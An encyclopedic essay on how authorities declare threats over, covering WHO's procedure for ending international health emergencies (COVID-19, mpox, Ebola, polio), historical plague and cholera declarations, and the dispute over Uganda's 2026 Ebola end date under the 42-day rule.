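# Official declarations that a global threat has ended, from pandemics to the Cold War

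## What a declaration that a threat has ended does

An end declaration is an official statement that a threat, or the emergency it caused, is over. City health boards have made them about plague, governments about the Cold War, and the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, about Ebola, swine flu and COVID-19. On 5 May 2023, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, told reporters in Geneva that he was declaring COVID-19 "over as a global health emergency" "with great hope". He immediately added that the disease was still a global health threat. According to WHO's transcript (2023), he said it had killed someone every three minutes in the week before, counting only the deaths that WHO knew about. The total that day was 765,222,932 cases and 6,921,614 deaths, according to UN News' *WHO chief declares end to COVID-19 as a global health emergency* (2023).

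"Over" can carry three different claims:

- The threat is gone, as smallpox is gone.
- The threat is still there but has fallen to a level that people accept, which is how most countries treat seasonal influenza.
- Extraordinary measures are no longer needed, even if the threat remains serious.

Tedros claimed only that the extraordinary measures could stop. He ended a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), the formal alarm that the Director-General can declare and end under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on diseases that cross borders. Didier Houssin chaired the Emergency Committee, the experts who advise the Director-General on starting, keeping or ending a PHEIC. He said at the same briefing that the virus was circulating in every country and that the pandemic was not over. One of his reasons for ending the PHEIC was that it exists to mobilise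 people quickly and does not suit an event that has become "sub-acute or chronic". That reason has little to do with how dangerous the disease was, since it could also apply to a disease that was killing far more people. He also cited lower mortality and wider immunity, which do concern the level of the threat, so in practice the case for stopping the measures was mixed with a claim that the threat had fallen.

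The audience also confused the end of the emergency with the end of the pandemic. The first journalist to speak asked whether the pandemic was over. Mike Ryan, who led WHO's emergencies programme, replied that WHO would never announce that it was. His colleague Maria Van Kerkhove then began a sentence about when the pandemic "could be declared over", stopped, and said she shouldn't have put it that way, because WHO declares neither the start nor the end of pandemics.

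An end declaration has four parts. The certifier is the person or body whose finding others accept as settling whether a threat has ended. The end criterion is the condition that must hold before the threat or the emergency counts as over. The evidence shows that the condition holds. The last part is what the declaration ends, which may be legal powers, duties, funding or just attention.

Tedros certified the end of the COVID-19 emergency on his committee's advice. Houssin told reporters that "the main criteria" had been met and named less mortality, more immunity and better access to tests, vaccines and treatment, but he gave no threshold for any of them. That day CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported WHO's latest figures, which showed nearly 2.8 million new cases and more than 17,000 deaths in a month. These were down 17% and 30% from the month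 before, though there were increases in three of WHO's regions. Houssin conceded that there were big gaps in surveillance and reporting. Formally, the declaration ended only the PHEIC.

### Why saying it changes anything

The virus was the same on 6 May as on 4 May, but its official status had changed. People write laws, contracts and budgets that depend on such a status, and what depends on it can end when the status does. Houssin's committee listed among the risks of its own advice that a change in the legal environment might make vaccines harder to get. Kate O'Brien, WHO's head of immunisation, answered that vaccines with emergency authorisation would keep it for the time being, while regulators moved them to ordinary authorisation.

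Private promises can also depend on when a threat ends. The drug company AstraZeneca promised to supply its vaccine without profit for the duration of the pandemic. Charters and Heitman (2021) point out in *How epidemics end* that the end of the pandemic would therefore mean a return to the company's normal business. WHO does not declare pandemics over, so it was never going to announce the date when the promise expired.

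The clearest non-legal example is funding. In 2016 Margaret Chan, then Director-General, ended the PHEIC for Ebola in West Africa. *The end, and what comes after* (Salisbury, Vargha and colleagues, 2025), an essay in the medical journal *The Lancet*, reports that international funding to the affected countries fell afterwards, but gives no figures. Donors might well have given less as cases fell even without the announcement, so the sequence only suggests that the declaration had an effect.

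A declaration can also change how people behave. In Scientific American's *People, Not Science, Decide When a Pandemic Is Over*, the historian Marion Dorsey says she believes that pandemics end partly because humans declare them over. When Frederick IV of Denmark announced the end of a plague epidemic in April 1712, he called a national day of prayer and reopened the city gates, which let merchants through even though there were still cases of plague.

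The power to end measures does not guarantee that people will believe a declaration, though. At the end of the same Baltic epidemic, the Danish king ordered his subjects to burn the beds and bedding of everyone who had been sick. Many refused because they had been sleeping in those beds while sickness and death rates fell, and they considered the epidemic already over. In medieval Europe, people managed without a declaration and took the return of Jews and other groups whom towns had banished during an outbreak as the sign that it was over. Charters and Heitman conclude that an official declaration is one part of an ending and is not enough on its own.

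### Ending by negotiation

Their larger thesis is that epidemics end through social and political negotiation as much as through biology, and at different times for different groups. They start from the fact that smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, so for nearly every other epidemic, "over" has to mean some level above zero. The standard definition of disease control is a reduction to a "locally acceptable level", and case counts alone can't show what level is acceptable. People weigh the disease against the burden of the restrictions, and those affected more by one than the other will reach different answers at different times.

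Charters and Heitman trace the non-zero criterion to John Graunt (1620–1674), whom many regard as the founder of epidemiology. Graunt worked from London's counts of deaths in the 16th and 17th centuries. He calculated the deaths ascribed to plague in each period, showed how to correct those numbers, and demonstrated the idea of excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond what ordinary times would bring. A plague epidemic ended, on his view, when plague deaths returned to their normal rate, and the normal rate was not zero. If $D_t$ is the number of plague deaths in period $t$ and $B$ is the usual number, the epidemic is over once

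$$D_t \le B, \quad B > 0.$$

Someone who takes the baseline $B$ from quiet years will date the end later than someone who takes it from a decade with frequent small outbreaks. The death counts alone are not enough to determine which years are ordinary.

English thanksgiving days for cholera in the 19th century followed the same logic. The usual wording, which thanked God for "the great decrease of cholera", was accurate. London alone recorded 11 cholera deaths in the week in 1849 when Queen Victoria declared a day of General Thanksgiving, and *The Times* explained that the deaths had lately run to hundreds and thousands.

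These examples seem to support a weaker claim than "negotiation". Charters and Heitman themselves say that the cholera declarations rested on steady falls in cases, which officials compared with earlier years and with other causes of death. That sounds like applying a criterion. If there was bargaining, it was probably over which criterion to use. The thesis is hard to test here, because Charters and Heitman also hold that official declarations conceal the negotiations behind them, so a record that shows no bargaining would be only weak evidence against it. The Danish bedding case is better evidence because the disagreement is visible.

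The claim about different groups is better supported. Western Europe's last outbreak of plague began in Marseille in 1720, but rodents still carry the disease and people in other parts of the world still regularly catch it. On the day Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency, Seth Berkley of Gavi, an alliance that supplies vaccines to poorer countries, said that about three in ten older adults in lower-income countries had not yet had two doses. In *How Pandemics End*, the historian Dora Vargha asked the *New York Times* reporter Kolata, "For whom does the epidemic end, and who gets to say?"

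### The end as an asymptote

Vargha and Jeremy Greene, a physician and historian of medicine at Johns Hopkins University, soon took that question further in *How Epidemics End*, a 2020 essay for *Boston Review*. They compare the end of an epidemic to an asymptote, a line that a curve approaches for ever without meeting. The disease fades until nobody can distinguish it from the background of a new normal.

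The strength of this claim depends on one word, which sources quote differently. Charters and Heitman quote Greene and Vargha as writing that an epidemic's end is "never disappearing", whereas Rose (2022), in *Closure and the Critical Epidemic Ending*, quotes "rarely disappearing". "Rarely" is the defensible version, because smallpox did disappear. A smooth curve such as $e^{-kt}$ never reaches zero, but case counts are whole numbers, so an outbreak can go from one case to none. The image of a curve that never reaches zero fits public attention better than infection, and that may be how Greene and Vargha mean it. In an extract from their essay on e-flux Conversations, they separate the biological epidemic from the social one, the disruption of ordinary life in the disease's name, and warn that the two need not recede on the same timeline.

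The *Lancet* essay, which Vargha co-wrote, is about the effects that remain after an epidemic fades. Paul Alexander caught polio in 1952, at the age of six, and from then on could move only his head, neck and mouth. He died in March 2024, the last person in the world living with an iron lung, a machine that breathes for the paralysed. In Brazil, many mothers became the main carers of children born with microcephaly (an abnormally small head) after the Zika epidemic. Their situation did not end when WHO declared the Zika emergency over, and Salisbury and colleagues write that some communities then found it harder to make their needs visible.

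Survivors' continuing paralysis doesn't make the declarations false, because paralysis is a consequence of the threat, and the declarations state only that transmission has stopped or that an emergency alert has been lifted. But survivors lost the claim on money and attention that had come with the emergency. The return of polio in Gaza in 2024, which the essay also mentions, is different because the threat itself came back. It suggests that even where a disease has gone, somebody has to keep up the measures that prevent its return.

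Rose draws a useful distinction between an ending and closure. An ending is somebody's decision about where a thing stops, while closure is the sense that one's questions have been answered and one's expectations met. People scarred by a disease can still lack closure after it is eradicated, and a public that has got used to an endemic virus can feel closure even though nobody has decided that it is over.

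### Ends with a date

Samuel Cohn, a historian at the University of Glasgow, thinks that historians have described the ends of epidemics as fainter than they were. In *Epidemics that End with a Bang* (2022), he distinguishes the end of one wave of a disease from the end of the disease itself, and finds something abrupt in both.

For single waves his best evidence comes from northern Italy in the 1570s. Milan's Health Board kept books that recorded deaths from plague across the city. It began easing quarantine in January 1576, and in mid-March the books showed no plague deaths for the first time since 1575. The board still declared nothing. It chose 20 January 1577, the feast of the plague saint Sebastian, and on that day the city celebrated its "liberation" with processions, artillery salutes and fireworks. Venice had been quicker. It announced the end of its epidemic in 1576, plague deaths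 returned, and they continued into the following year. The second Venetian declaration, on 22 July 1577, held, and the city has marked it every year since. (Cohn contrasts these festivals with WHO's declarations, which he describes as administrative decisions without celebration. That is a little unfair: Liberians wore "Ebola free" T-shirts after early announcements that their outbreak was over, though the disease came back twice.)

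Cohn denies that plague dwindled away. The last great outbreak in a region was often its worst since the Black Death. Plague killed half of Milan and a third of Venice around 1630, and half the population of Marseille and its surroundings in the 1720s. None of these places had another great plague, so the end can be dated, at least roughly. But no authority could have announced it at the time. Cohn says that nobody in London knew the plague of 1665–1666 would be Britain's last major one, and that people in Palermo went on fearing plague long after the city's last outbreak in 1624.

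Cohn and his opponents disagree less than their titles suggest. Charters and Heitman accept that authorities declared SARS, the respiratory disease that spread in 2003, over when human cases ceased, and they treat smallpox as a true eradication. Whether a threat has a clear end depends on whether it can fall to zero and stay there, and whether anyone can tell that it has. Influenza never falls to zero. Plague disappeared from Western Europe, but people realized this only generations later.

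### Too early and too late

A declaration is premature if it is made while the threat persists, as Venice's was in 1576. It is late if it comes well after the threat has gone, or never comes. Greene and Vargha warn of relaxing before the biological threat has passed in the first case, and of restrictions that nobody can properly lift in the second.

Whether a declaration was premature depends on what it claimed. COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a week in May 2023, but that alone does not make Tedros's declaration premature, because he had not said that the virus was gone. It would have been premature if the world had still needed the emergency measures. Venice's declaration was more clearly premature, because the city claimed deliverance from plague and then went on burying plague victims.

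Milan is harder to classify. The city celebrated with fireworks ten months after its death books first showed no deaths from the disease. That looks late, but the Health Board had begun to relax the quarantine before the deaths stopped, so householders could go outdoors before the celebration. A delay does less harm when few restrictions remain for the declaration to lift.

WHO may never declare an end to the COVID-19 pandemic, as distinct from the emergency. According to The Conversation's *How the pandemic's narratives are still unfolding, five years on* (2025), traditional metrics indicated by March 2025 that the pandemic had ended, although the disease had not disappeared. Ryan had already told reporters not to expect an announcement, saying that most pandemics truly end when the next one begins.

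## How the World Health Organization ends an international health emergency

WHO ends public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs), but it won't announce the end of a pandemic. Its Directors-General have declared nine PHEICs since 2009 and ended seven of them. The rules for ending one are only a few sentences long, and until September 2025 they contained no criterion for when an emergency ends.

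### Who decides, and in what order

An event is a PHEIC if it meets three conditions: it is extraordinary, it poses a health risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and it may require a coordinated international response. None of the conditions specifies a number of cases or deaths, and the Regulations do not define "extraordinary". WHO explains it as serious, sudden, unusual or unexpected, which clarifies the term only slightly.

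The Director-General declares a PHEIC under Article 12 of the Regulations, after consulting the country where the event is occurring. If they agree that it is an emergency, he needs the Emergency Committee only for advice on temporary recommendations, the non-binding measures that WHO asks countries to take. If they can't agree within 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether the event is an emergency. On 17 May 2026, Tedros declared a PHEIC for an outbreak of Ebola disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) and Uganda without first convening the committee. According to TimesLIVE's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda health emergency of international concern* (2026), he had consulted the affected states and said that a committee would meet urgently afterwards.

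The Regulations offer no such short cut for ending an emergency:

1. Someone raises the question. Usually this happens because the temporary recommendations are about to run out, but an affected state can also propose an end and argue for it in front of the committee.
2. The Director-General consults the states where the emergency occurred. They have no veto.
3. The Emergency Committee meets and gives its view. The Director-General picks its members from a roster of experts, separately for each event, and at least one of them should be the nominee of an affected state.
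4. The Director-General decides, and tells all the states what he decided and what the committee thought.

The committee's advice does not bind the Director-General. In July 2022, nine members opposed declaring a PHEIC for mpox, a viral disease related to smallpox, and six supported it. Tedros declared one anyway. There is no well-known case of a Director-General overruling a committee on whether to end an emergency.

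Temporary recommendations expire three months after the Director-General issues them, and he can extend them by up to three months at a time. The PHEIC itself has no expiry date, so it would remain in force even if the recommendations lapsed. In practice, the expiry of the recommendations prompts a review of the emergency, because the Director-General has to go back to the committee to extend them and the committee then reviews both.

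Article 15 also sets a time limit on temporary recommendations, which may not continue beyond the second World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, after WHO determines that there is an emergency. WHO seems to interpret this limit very generously. Polio became a PHEIC on 5 May 2014, so its limit should have fallen in 2015, but Tedros was still extending the polio recommendations in August 2026. This makes sense only if each decision to keep the emergency counts as a new determination and restarts the time limit, which would then have little effect.

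### What the 2024 amendments changed

Article 12(5) of the International Health Regulations governs how the WHO ends an emergency. Under the 2005 version, the Director-General consulted the affected state and then decided whether the emergency was over. The article left the criterion for that decision to the Director-General.

The World Health Assembly amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. Under the new text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024), an emergency ends when "it no longer meets the relevant definition". Before deciding, the Director-General must consider what the affected states have told him, the committee's advice, the scientific evidence, and the risks that the event will harm health, spread internationally or disrupt international traffic.

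This is a real criterion for ending an emergency, but it is easier to meet than it sounds. An event must satisfy all three conditions to be a PHEIC, so it stops being one as soon as it fails any of them. An emergency can properly end while the disease is still crossing borders and killing people, because the disease has become ordinary. COVID-19's emergency ended more or less this way a year before the amendment, so the new wording probably describes what WHO was already doing. WHO has not yet ended an emergency under the new wording, which took effect on 19 September 2025, two weeks after the most recent emergency ended.

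The amendments also created a new tier, the "pandemic emergency". It is a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four more conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within multiple states.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption.
- It requires rapid and equitable international action that involves the whole of government and society.

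A high risk of spread, strain on health systems and disruption is enough to meet those three criteria for a pandemic emergency. WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) describes the new tier as a higher level of alert than a PHEIC. The Ebola outbreak of May 2026 was the first new PHEIC after the change, and Tedros determined that it was not a pandemic emergency. No Director-General has declared a pandemic emergency so far.

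The word "relevant" in the end criterion allows a two-step ending, in which an event stops being a pandemic emergency before it stops being a PHEIC. COVID-19 would probably have stopped being a pandemic emergency well before May 2023, since by then it was no longer overwhelming hospitals in most countries. A two-step ending would give the public more information. It would also bring WHO close to the announcement Ryan said it would never make, because many people will hear "the pandemic emergency is over" as "the pandemic is over".

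WHO says the 2024 amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025 "generally", because amendments bind every party to the Regulations except those that reject them in time. The United States rejected them in July 2025. Its health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and its secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that they threatened American sovereignty. Italy and other states also rejected them. A state that rejects the amendments keeps the 2005 text, but this makes little practical difference to how emergencies end, because the Director-General makes one decision for all states and can't apply the 2024 criterion to Germany and the 2005 text to Italy.

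### Nine emergencies

| Emergency | Start | End | Stated reason for ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 influenza (swine flu) | April 2009 | August 2010 | The virus had largely run its course |
| Polio | 5 May 2014 | Continuing | |
| Ebola, West Africa | 8 August 2014 | 29 March 2016 | No longer extraordinary; low risk of international spread; countries could contain new clusters |
| Zika and microcephaly | 1 February 2016 | 18 November 2016 | The disease needed a long-term programme instead of an emergency response |
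| Ebola, eastern DRC | 17 July 2019 | 26 June 2020 | The outbreak was over |
| COVID-19 | 30 January 2020 | 5 May 2023 | Fewer deaths and hospital admissions; high immunity; no longer unusual |
| Mpox | 23 July 2022 | 11 May 2023 | Sustained fall in cases |
| Mpox, new variant | 14 August 2024 | 5 September 2025 | Sustained fall in cases and deaths |
| Ebola (Bundibugyo virus), DRC and Uganda | 17 May 2026 | Continuing | |

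Some news sites have added a hantavirus event of 2026 to this list, but WHO never declared it a PHEIC.

The emergency in eastern DRC was the only one that WHO ended on the grounds that the outbreak had stopped. When it ended the other six, the disease was still infecting people somewhere.

Polio, by contrast, is still a PHEIC although its wild form has become rare. Daily Pakistan's *Pakistan faces WHO's Fresh Travel Restrictions over Polio Threat* (2026) reports that the Emergency Committee unanimously found that polio was still a PHEIC, and that Tedros extended the measures from 21 August 2026. Afghanistan and Pakistan had recorded four cases of wild polio between them that year. COVID-19 was killing far more people when it lost the same status. The difference presumably comes from what governments are trying to do. They have decided to eradicate polio, so any spread across a border threatens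 the whole project and counts as extraordinary, whereas nobody was trying to eradicate COVID-19. The polio committee also warned against treating the fall in cases as proof that the vaccination programme was good enough, since 57 environmental samples in Pakistan had tested positive for the virus by then. (The emergency covers outbreaks that descend from the weakened virus in oral vaccine too, which are more widespread.)

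The polio committee met again on 30 September 2026. In November, TravelHealthPro's *Polio* (2026), a page of advice for British travellers, still treated the emergency as current.

The Ebola emergency is far from over. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports 11,613 confirmed cases in the DRC by 17 November, including 5,678 deaths, with the virus still spreading in 48 health zones. The committee met for the third time that day and advised Tedros to keep the PHEIC, which he did on 18 November. Daily Sabah's *DRC's Ebola crisis deepens as WHO maintains international emergency* quotes him as saying there were 400 to 500 new infections a week. On 27 November WHO (2026) published new recommendations calling for better security and faster research.

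Uganda had detected no new cases since 16 July, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026). A PHEIC covers an event rather than a single country, so a country can get rid of the disease within its borders long before the emergency ends.

### How the COVID-19 emergency ended

The Emergency Committee began preparing for the end of the COVID-19 emergency months before it advised ending it. At its fourteenth meeting, in January 2023, it concluded that COVID-19 was still a PHEIC but that the pandemic was probably at a transition point. Tedros agreed and kept the emergency in place. Countries had reported more than 170,000 deaths in the previous eight weeks, many of them from the wave in China after the government dropped its strict controls. The committee also asked WHO's staff how the world could keep paying attention to COVID-19, and what would happen to the authorisation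 of vaccines, tests and drugs, if the PHEIC ended.

The staff brought their answers to the fifteenth meeting, a five-hour video meeting on 4 May 2023. WHO's report of the meeting (2023) lists the three criteria the committee considered: whether COVID-19 was still an extraordinary event, whether it was a risk to other states through international spread, and whether it might require a coordinated international response. The committee clearly answered only the first. Its members agreed that the virus would keep circulating widely and evolving, but that it was "no longer an unusual or unexpected event".

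The report contains no finding that the virus had stopped being a risk to other states, which would have been hard to defend while WHO still rated the global risk as high. The committee also did not find that countries no longer needed to coordinate, and it stressed that this was not the time to dismantle systems. One unmet condition was enough to end the emergency, by the logic that the 2024 amendment later made explicit.

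The committee relied on several kinds of evidence:

- Weekly deaths, hospital admissions and intensive-care admissions had fallen a long way since the start of the pandemic.
- Most people had some immunity from infection, vaccination or both. Countries had given 13.3 billion doses of vaccine, and 89% of health workers and 82% of adults over 60 had completed a first course.
- The variants then in circulation did not seem to cause more severe disease than earlier Omicron variants.
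- Doctors had become better at treating patients.

The falling counts are weaker evidence than they look. Tedros told the same meeting that reporting to WHO had declined significantly, so reported deaths would have fallen somewhat even if actual deaths had not. The vaccination figures give the share of people who had ever completed a first course, which meant one or two doses, possibly two years earlier. They don't show how much protection those people still had. The steady severity of the virus is probably the best of these reasons, because it depends less on complete case counts. Together, these reasons make a good argument that the danger had fallen. But without a threshold, another committee could have used the same evidence to end the emergency in January or to keep it until the autumn.

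The committee also considered the benefits and drawbacks of keeping the PHEIC in place. This is not one of the three criteria, and the report does not show how much it mattered.

The staff, like O'Brien, said that authorisations need not end with the PHEIC. The Director-General could keep WHO's Emergency Use Listing, its procedure for assessing products without full approval, open while the makers of listed vaccines and tests applied for prequalification, WHO's ordinary approval. COVAX, the international scheme that supplied vaccines to poorer countries, would keep providing funded doses through 2023. Most drugs for COVID-19 were older medicines that regulators had already licensed for other diseases, and their status did not depend on the emergency either. WHO could not promise that manufacturers would keep making the products. American authorisations depended on separate domestic declarations.

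Tedros accepted the advice the next day and issued seven temporary recommendations, which Article 15 allows even after an emergency has ended, to prevent its return or detect it early. He asked countries to keep reporting deaths and variants, to move COVID-19 vaccination into their routine programmes and to keep lifting travel restrictions, including any requirement for proof of vaccination. He planned to replace these with standing recommendations, which give longer-lasting advice for a continuing risk, and issued those in August 2023. The committee noted that he could convene it again if the situation worsened.

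### Mpox, twice

On 11 May 2023, six days after the COVID-19 decision, Tedros ended the mpox emergency, which he had declared against the advice of most of his committee. This time the committee agreed with him. Countries had reported almost 90% fewer cases in the previous three months than in the three months before. He said the virus was still affecting communities in every region, including Africa, where scientists did not yet understand its transmission well.

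Fifteen months later, WHO declared mpox a PHEIC again. A new variant was spreading in the DRC, which had about 96% of the more than 15,600 cases that countries had reported by mid-August 2024. The May 2023 ending was not premature, because the first emergency concerned the sudden worldwide spread of a different strain, and that spread had declined. WHO's choice of what to count is easier to criticize, because a fall in the global total could hide a problem that was getting worse in one country. Mpox had been killing people in central Africa for decades before it reached Europe and the Americas.

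WHO and the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's health agency, openly disagreed about the second ending. Africa CDC can declare its own public health emergency of continental security, and it did so for the first time on 13 August 2024, a day before WHO declared its PHEIC. When Tedros ended the PHEIC on 5 September 2025, he cited sustained declines in cases and deaths in the DRC and other countries, including Burundi, Sierra Leone and Uganda. Africa CDC kept its emergency in place. Its advisers accepted that cases were falling overall, but they cited fresh surges in several countries and thought it was too early to relax. Africa CDC lifted the continental emergency in January 2026, more than four months after WHO ended the PHEIC.

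Both agencies could have been right. WHO's definition concerns an extraordinary risk to countries in general, while Africa CDC is responsible for the continent where nearly all the mpox deaths were happening, so a fall that satisfied WHO could reasonably leave Africa CDC worried. Both had roughly the same figures, so they disagreed about the criterion for ending an emergency and how much caution it called for. It's difficult to say who judged better, because mpox did not surge back in the months after WHO's decision, but Africa CDC's emergency was still in force then and may have helped.

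WHO also kept its advice in place in September 2025, extending its standing recommendations on mpox to August 2026. A health ministry in an affected country would therefore have faced a current emergency, a former emergency and continuing recommendations for the same disease.

### Binary, opaque and political

WHO's own advisers complained that a PHEIC is binary. In January 2020 the COVID-19 committee, which had just failed to agree on whether to recommend a PHEIC, asked for an intermediate level of alert. Member states later discussed intermediate alerts and regional emergencies, but in 2024 they adopted a level above the PHEIC instead. The new level helps at the start of a very bad pandemic but does little when an emergency is fading, because the Director-General still has to choose between a PHEIC and no PHEIC.

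WHO has found ways around this. Standing recommendations work as an unofficial lower tier. The polio committee also assesses countries individually. TravelHealthPro lists 21 countries and territories whose status changed at the September 2026 meeting, and the committee monitors a country for 12 months after it counts as "no longer infected". The Regulations don't seem to prevent other committees from assessing countries this way, and the approach would have suited mpox well.

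The criticism that the process is opaque is harder to answer. Until 2011 WHO did not publish the names of committee members, and members must still keep their discussions confidential. The reports give a collective view, so outsiders usually can't tell whether the committee was unanimous or closely divided about ending an emergency. Confidentiality has a purpose, since experts may have to criticise governments that nominated or employ them. But WHO can reveal more, as it did over mpox in 2022, when Tedros disclosed that the committee had split and WHO published the arguments on both sides.

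Critics also object that committees use reasons from outside the Regulations. In April 2019 the committee on Ebola in eastern DRC advised against a PHEIC because it saw "no added benefit" in one, although the definition of a PHEIC does not require a declaration to bring any benefit. In June, with more than 1,400 people dead and cases in Uganda, the committee again advised against it, judging the risk of wider international spread to be low and the risk of damage to the Congolese economy to be high. Some had argued that a PHEIC would raise money, and Tedros replied that this was not a proper reason to declare one. That seems right under the Regulations, but the same objection applies to the committee's concern about the economy, and to the COVID-19 committee's discussion of the benefits of keeping the emergency in 2023.

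Most evidence of political influence concerns how emergencies start. In *Delays in Global Disease Outbreak Responses*, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg (2018) examined early public health emergencies of international concern (PHEICs) and suggested that responses came faster when Americans had caught the disease. With so few cases, this is only a hypothesis. In 2022 a *Lancet* commission called the world's response to COVID-19 a "massive global failure on multiple levels". WHO replied that the commission had left out or misinterpreted several things, including the speed of WHO's actions and the history of the PHEIC.

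The evidence of political influence is thinner for endings. American pressure is not needed to explain why WHO ended the COVID-19 emergency six days before the United States ended its main domestic one, because the committee had been asking since January how to manage an ending. Politics probably had a milder influence, though. Tedros told the May meeting that pandemic fatigue was growing, and keeping an emergency in place after governments have stopped listening makes the next declaration less effective.

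### Certifying without the United States

The United States left WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump gave notice. This does not change the formal process for ending a PHEIC, because the Director-General does not need any member's consent. US emergency powers already depended on the country's own declarations.

WHO needs others to accept its findings, and a government that has left the organisation can more easily treat an end declaration as one opinion among several. Other governments may do the same if they see no harm in it. So far there is little sign of this. Tedros declared the Ebola emergency in May 2026, four months after the United States left WHO. Both affected governments cooperated, and news organisations around the world reported the declaration as the official alarm.

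The loss of money and information probably matters more. The United States had been WHO's largest funder, and WHO needs staff and laboratories to know whether a disease is declining. Daily Sabah reports that funding shortages, armed conflict, strikes and unpaid wages were hampering the Ebola response in November 2026, though it isn't clear how much of the funding shortage resulted from the American withdrawal. A future emergency with many cases in the United States would be harder to handle, because the Director-General would need evidence of the disease's decline from a government outside WHO. If he didn't get it, he would have to decide whether the emergency had ended while a large part of the data was missing.

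## Counting days without cases: when an outbreak is declared over

When Ebola breaks out in a single country, the health ministry and WHO normally declare the outbreak over after 42 days without a new case. This convention, the 42-day rule, sets the wait at twice the longest usual incubation period (the time between infection and the first symptoms). Declaring an outbreak over is a stronger claim than ending a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), because it means that transmission in the country has stopped. It also has a numerical criterion, while ending a PHEIC does not.

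### Where the number comes from

Doctors treat 21 days as the longest usual incubation period for Ebola, so anyone who catches the virus from the last known patient should fall ill within 21 days of their last contact. If nobody notices that person's illness, the people they infect should start to fall ill over the following weeks. The health service has another chance to find them during the second 21 days.

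According to WHO's own figures, incubation can last longer than the supposed maximum of 21 days. In October 2014, WHO reported that about 95% of confirmed cases in West Africa had incubation periods of up to 21 days, and 98% had periods of up to 42 days. At those rates, about one infected person in twenty would still have no symptoms after 21 days, and one in fifty after 42.

The count has started from different events. During the West African epidemic, a WHO subcommittee set the end date for each outbreak. In Nigeria, a traveller from Liberia had set off a chain of 19 infections. The 42 days there ran from the last day anyone in the country had contact with a confirmed or probable case, according to Infection Control Today's *WHO Declares End of Ebola Outbreak in Nigeria* (2014). In Guinea a year later, WHO counted from the last patient's second negative test. Telegraph.ng's *Uganda declares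 end of 6th Ebola outbreak* (2025) reports that Uganda's health ministry counted from the day the last confirmed patient left hospital. These dates usually fall close together, and all approximate the last time a known patient could have infected someone.

Six weeks without reported cases is weak evidence that an outbreak is over unless people are looking for cases. Senegal had a single Ebola patient in 2014, a man who had travelled from Guinea. Health workers monitored 74 of his close contacts, and he tested negative on 5 September. PAHO (2014), WHO's regional office for the Americas, reported that Senegal still kept up active case finding for 42 days to detect any unreported infections. When Uganda faced the same situation twelve years later, there was already a precedent for applying the full 42-day count to one imported case with well-monitored contacts.

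### Uganda's two end dates

Uganda declared its Ebola outbreak on 15 May 2026 and confirmed 20 cases, 15 of them infected in the DRC and five in Uganda. The last patient infected in Uganda left hospital on 16 June. The last remaining patient, a Congolese man, left on 16 July, and WHO's Uganda office announced that the countdown had begun. Any new case, even an imported one, would reset the count to day zero, according to the office's press release, which is carried in full in Zawya's *Uganda begins countdown to end of Ebola outbreak* (2026). Health workers had followed up all 836 contacts, and officials had strengthened surveillance in 36 high-risk districts and at 38 points of entry.

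The health minister, Chris Baryomunsi, presided over the patient's discharge. He said Uganda had to maintain heightened surveillance throughout the countdown WHO required, according to allAfrica's *East Africa* (2026). Twelve days later, on 28 July, he declared the outbreak over.

News reports and official statements differ on whether the minister declared the end of the outbreak or only the end of local transmission. Xinhua's *Uganda declares end of Ebola outbreak* (2026) quotes him as announcing "the end of the 2026 Ebola disease outbreak" and adding, "Today, Uganda is Ebola-free," so he was declaring the whole outbreak over. The narrower reading came from WHO the next day, in remarks that SANA, the Syrian state news agency, took from Agence France-Presse. WHO said the declaration meant that, in the ministry's assessment, Uganda had documented no continuing local transmission, not that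 the danger had passed. By the end of August, WHO was describing the July announcement as if the ministry had only ever claimed an end to local transmission.

The ministry defended the declaration with two somewhat inconsistent arguments. Baryomunsi told reporters that Uganda had completed the 42 days, counting from 16 June, when the last Ugandan patient left hospital. He left out the Congolese patient because the man had entered the country hidden in a cargo truck and, as quoted in allAfrica's *Uganda Declares End of 2026 Ebola Outbreak* (2026), "had no contacts at all". In its written statement, the ministry instead argued that 42 days should not be the only basis for declaring an imported outbreak over when investigators know its source, have linked every case and have followed every contact.

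The count from 16 June is the weaker argument. Uganda reported its last new case on 21 June, five days after that count began, so on 28 July the country had gone only 37 days without a new case. WHO had already said that an imported case would restart the clock. The claim about contacts is also doubtful. The man may have met nobody on the road, but hospital staff cared for him until mid-July, and Uganda's five local infections were all among contacts and health workers linked to imported patients. A nurse whom he infected on his last day in hospital could have fallen ill as late as 6 August. (The hospital released him only after a second negative test, so he had probably stopped being infectious some days earlier.)

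The written argument is better because, if investigators really have found every case and every contact, they know more than they could learn from a count of days alone. But they would also believe they had found everyone if they had missed somebody, and the extra weeks exist to catch such mistakes.

WHO replied by restating the standard that the 42 days run from the last possible exposure linked to the last case, and said it would keep monitoring from 16 July to check for overlooked chains of infection, Alwakeel News reports. Its regional director for Africa, Mohamed Janabi, was more accommodating. On a visit to Uganda a week later, he said that people should judge the country by how well its response had worked rather than by how strictly it kept to timelines, according to allAfrica's *Uganda* (2026). He did not directly contradict WHO's earlier statement, but a journalist who heard both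 could reasonably have wondered whether WHO considered the outbreak over.

Foreign readers had little chance of noticing the dispute. In the Associated Press report *Uganda declares itself Ebola-free as Congo continues to struggle with the outbreak*, Muhumuza (2026) wrote that the last patient had left hospital on 16 June and that Uganda had waited the 42 days WHO recommends. TravelHealthPro's *Ebola disease in Uganda* (2026) gave British travellers the same date.

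In its July statement, the ministry assured investors and tourists that Uganda was safe. But Diana Atwine, the ministry's most senior civil servant, said in August that governments that had imposed travel restrictions had been waiting for the 42 days to finish before reviewing them, as allAfrica later reported. The early declaration therefore seems to have gained Uganda very little.

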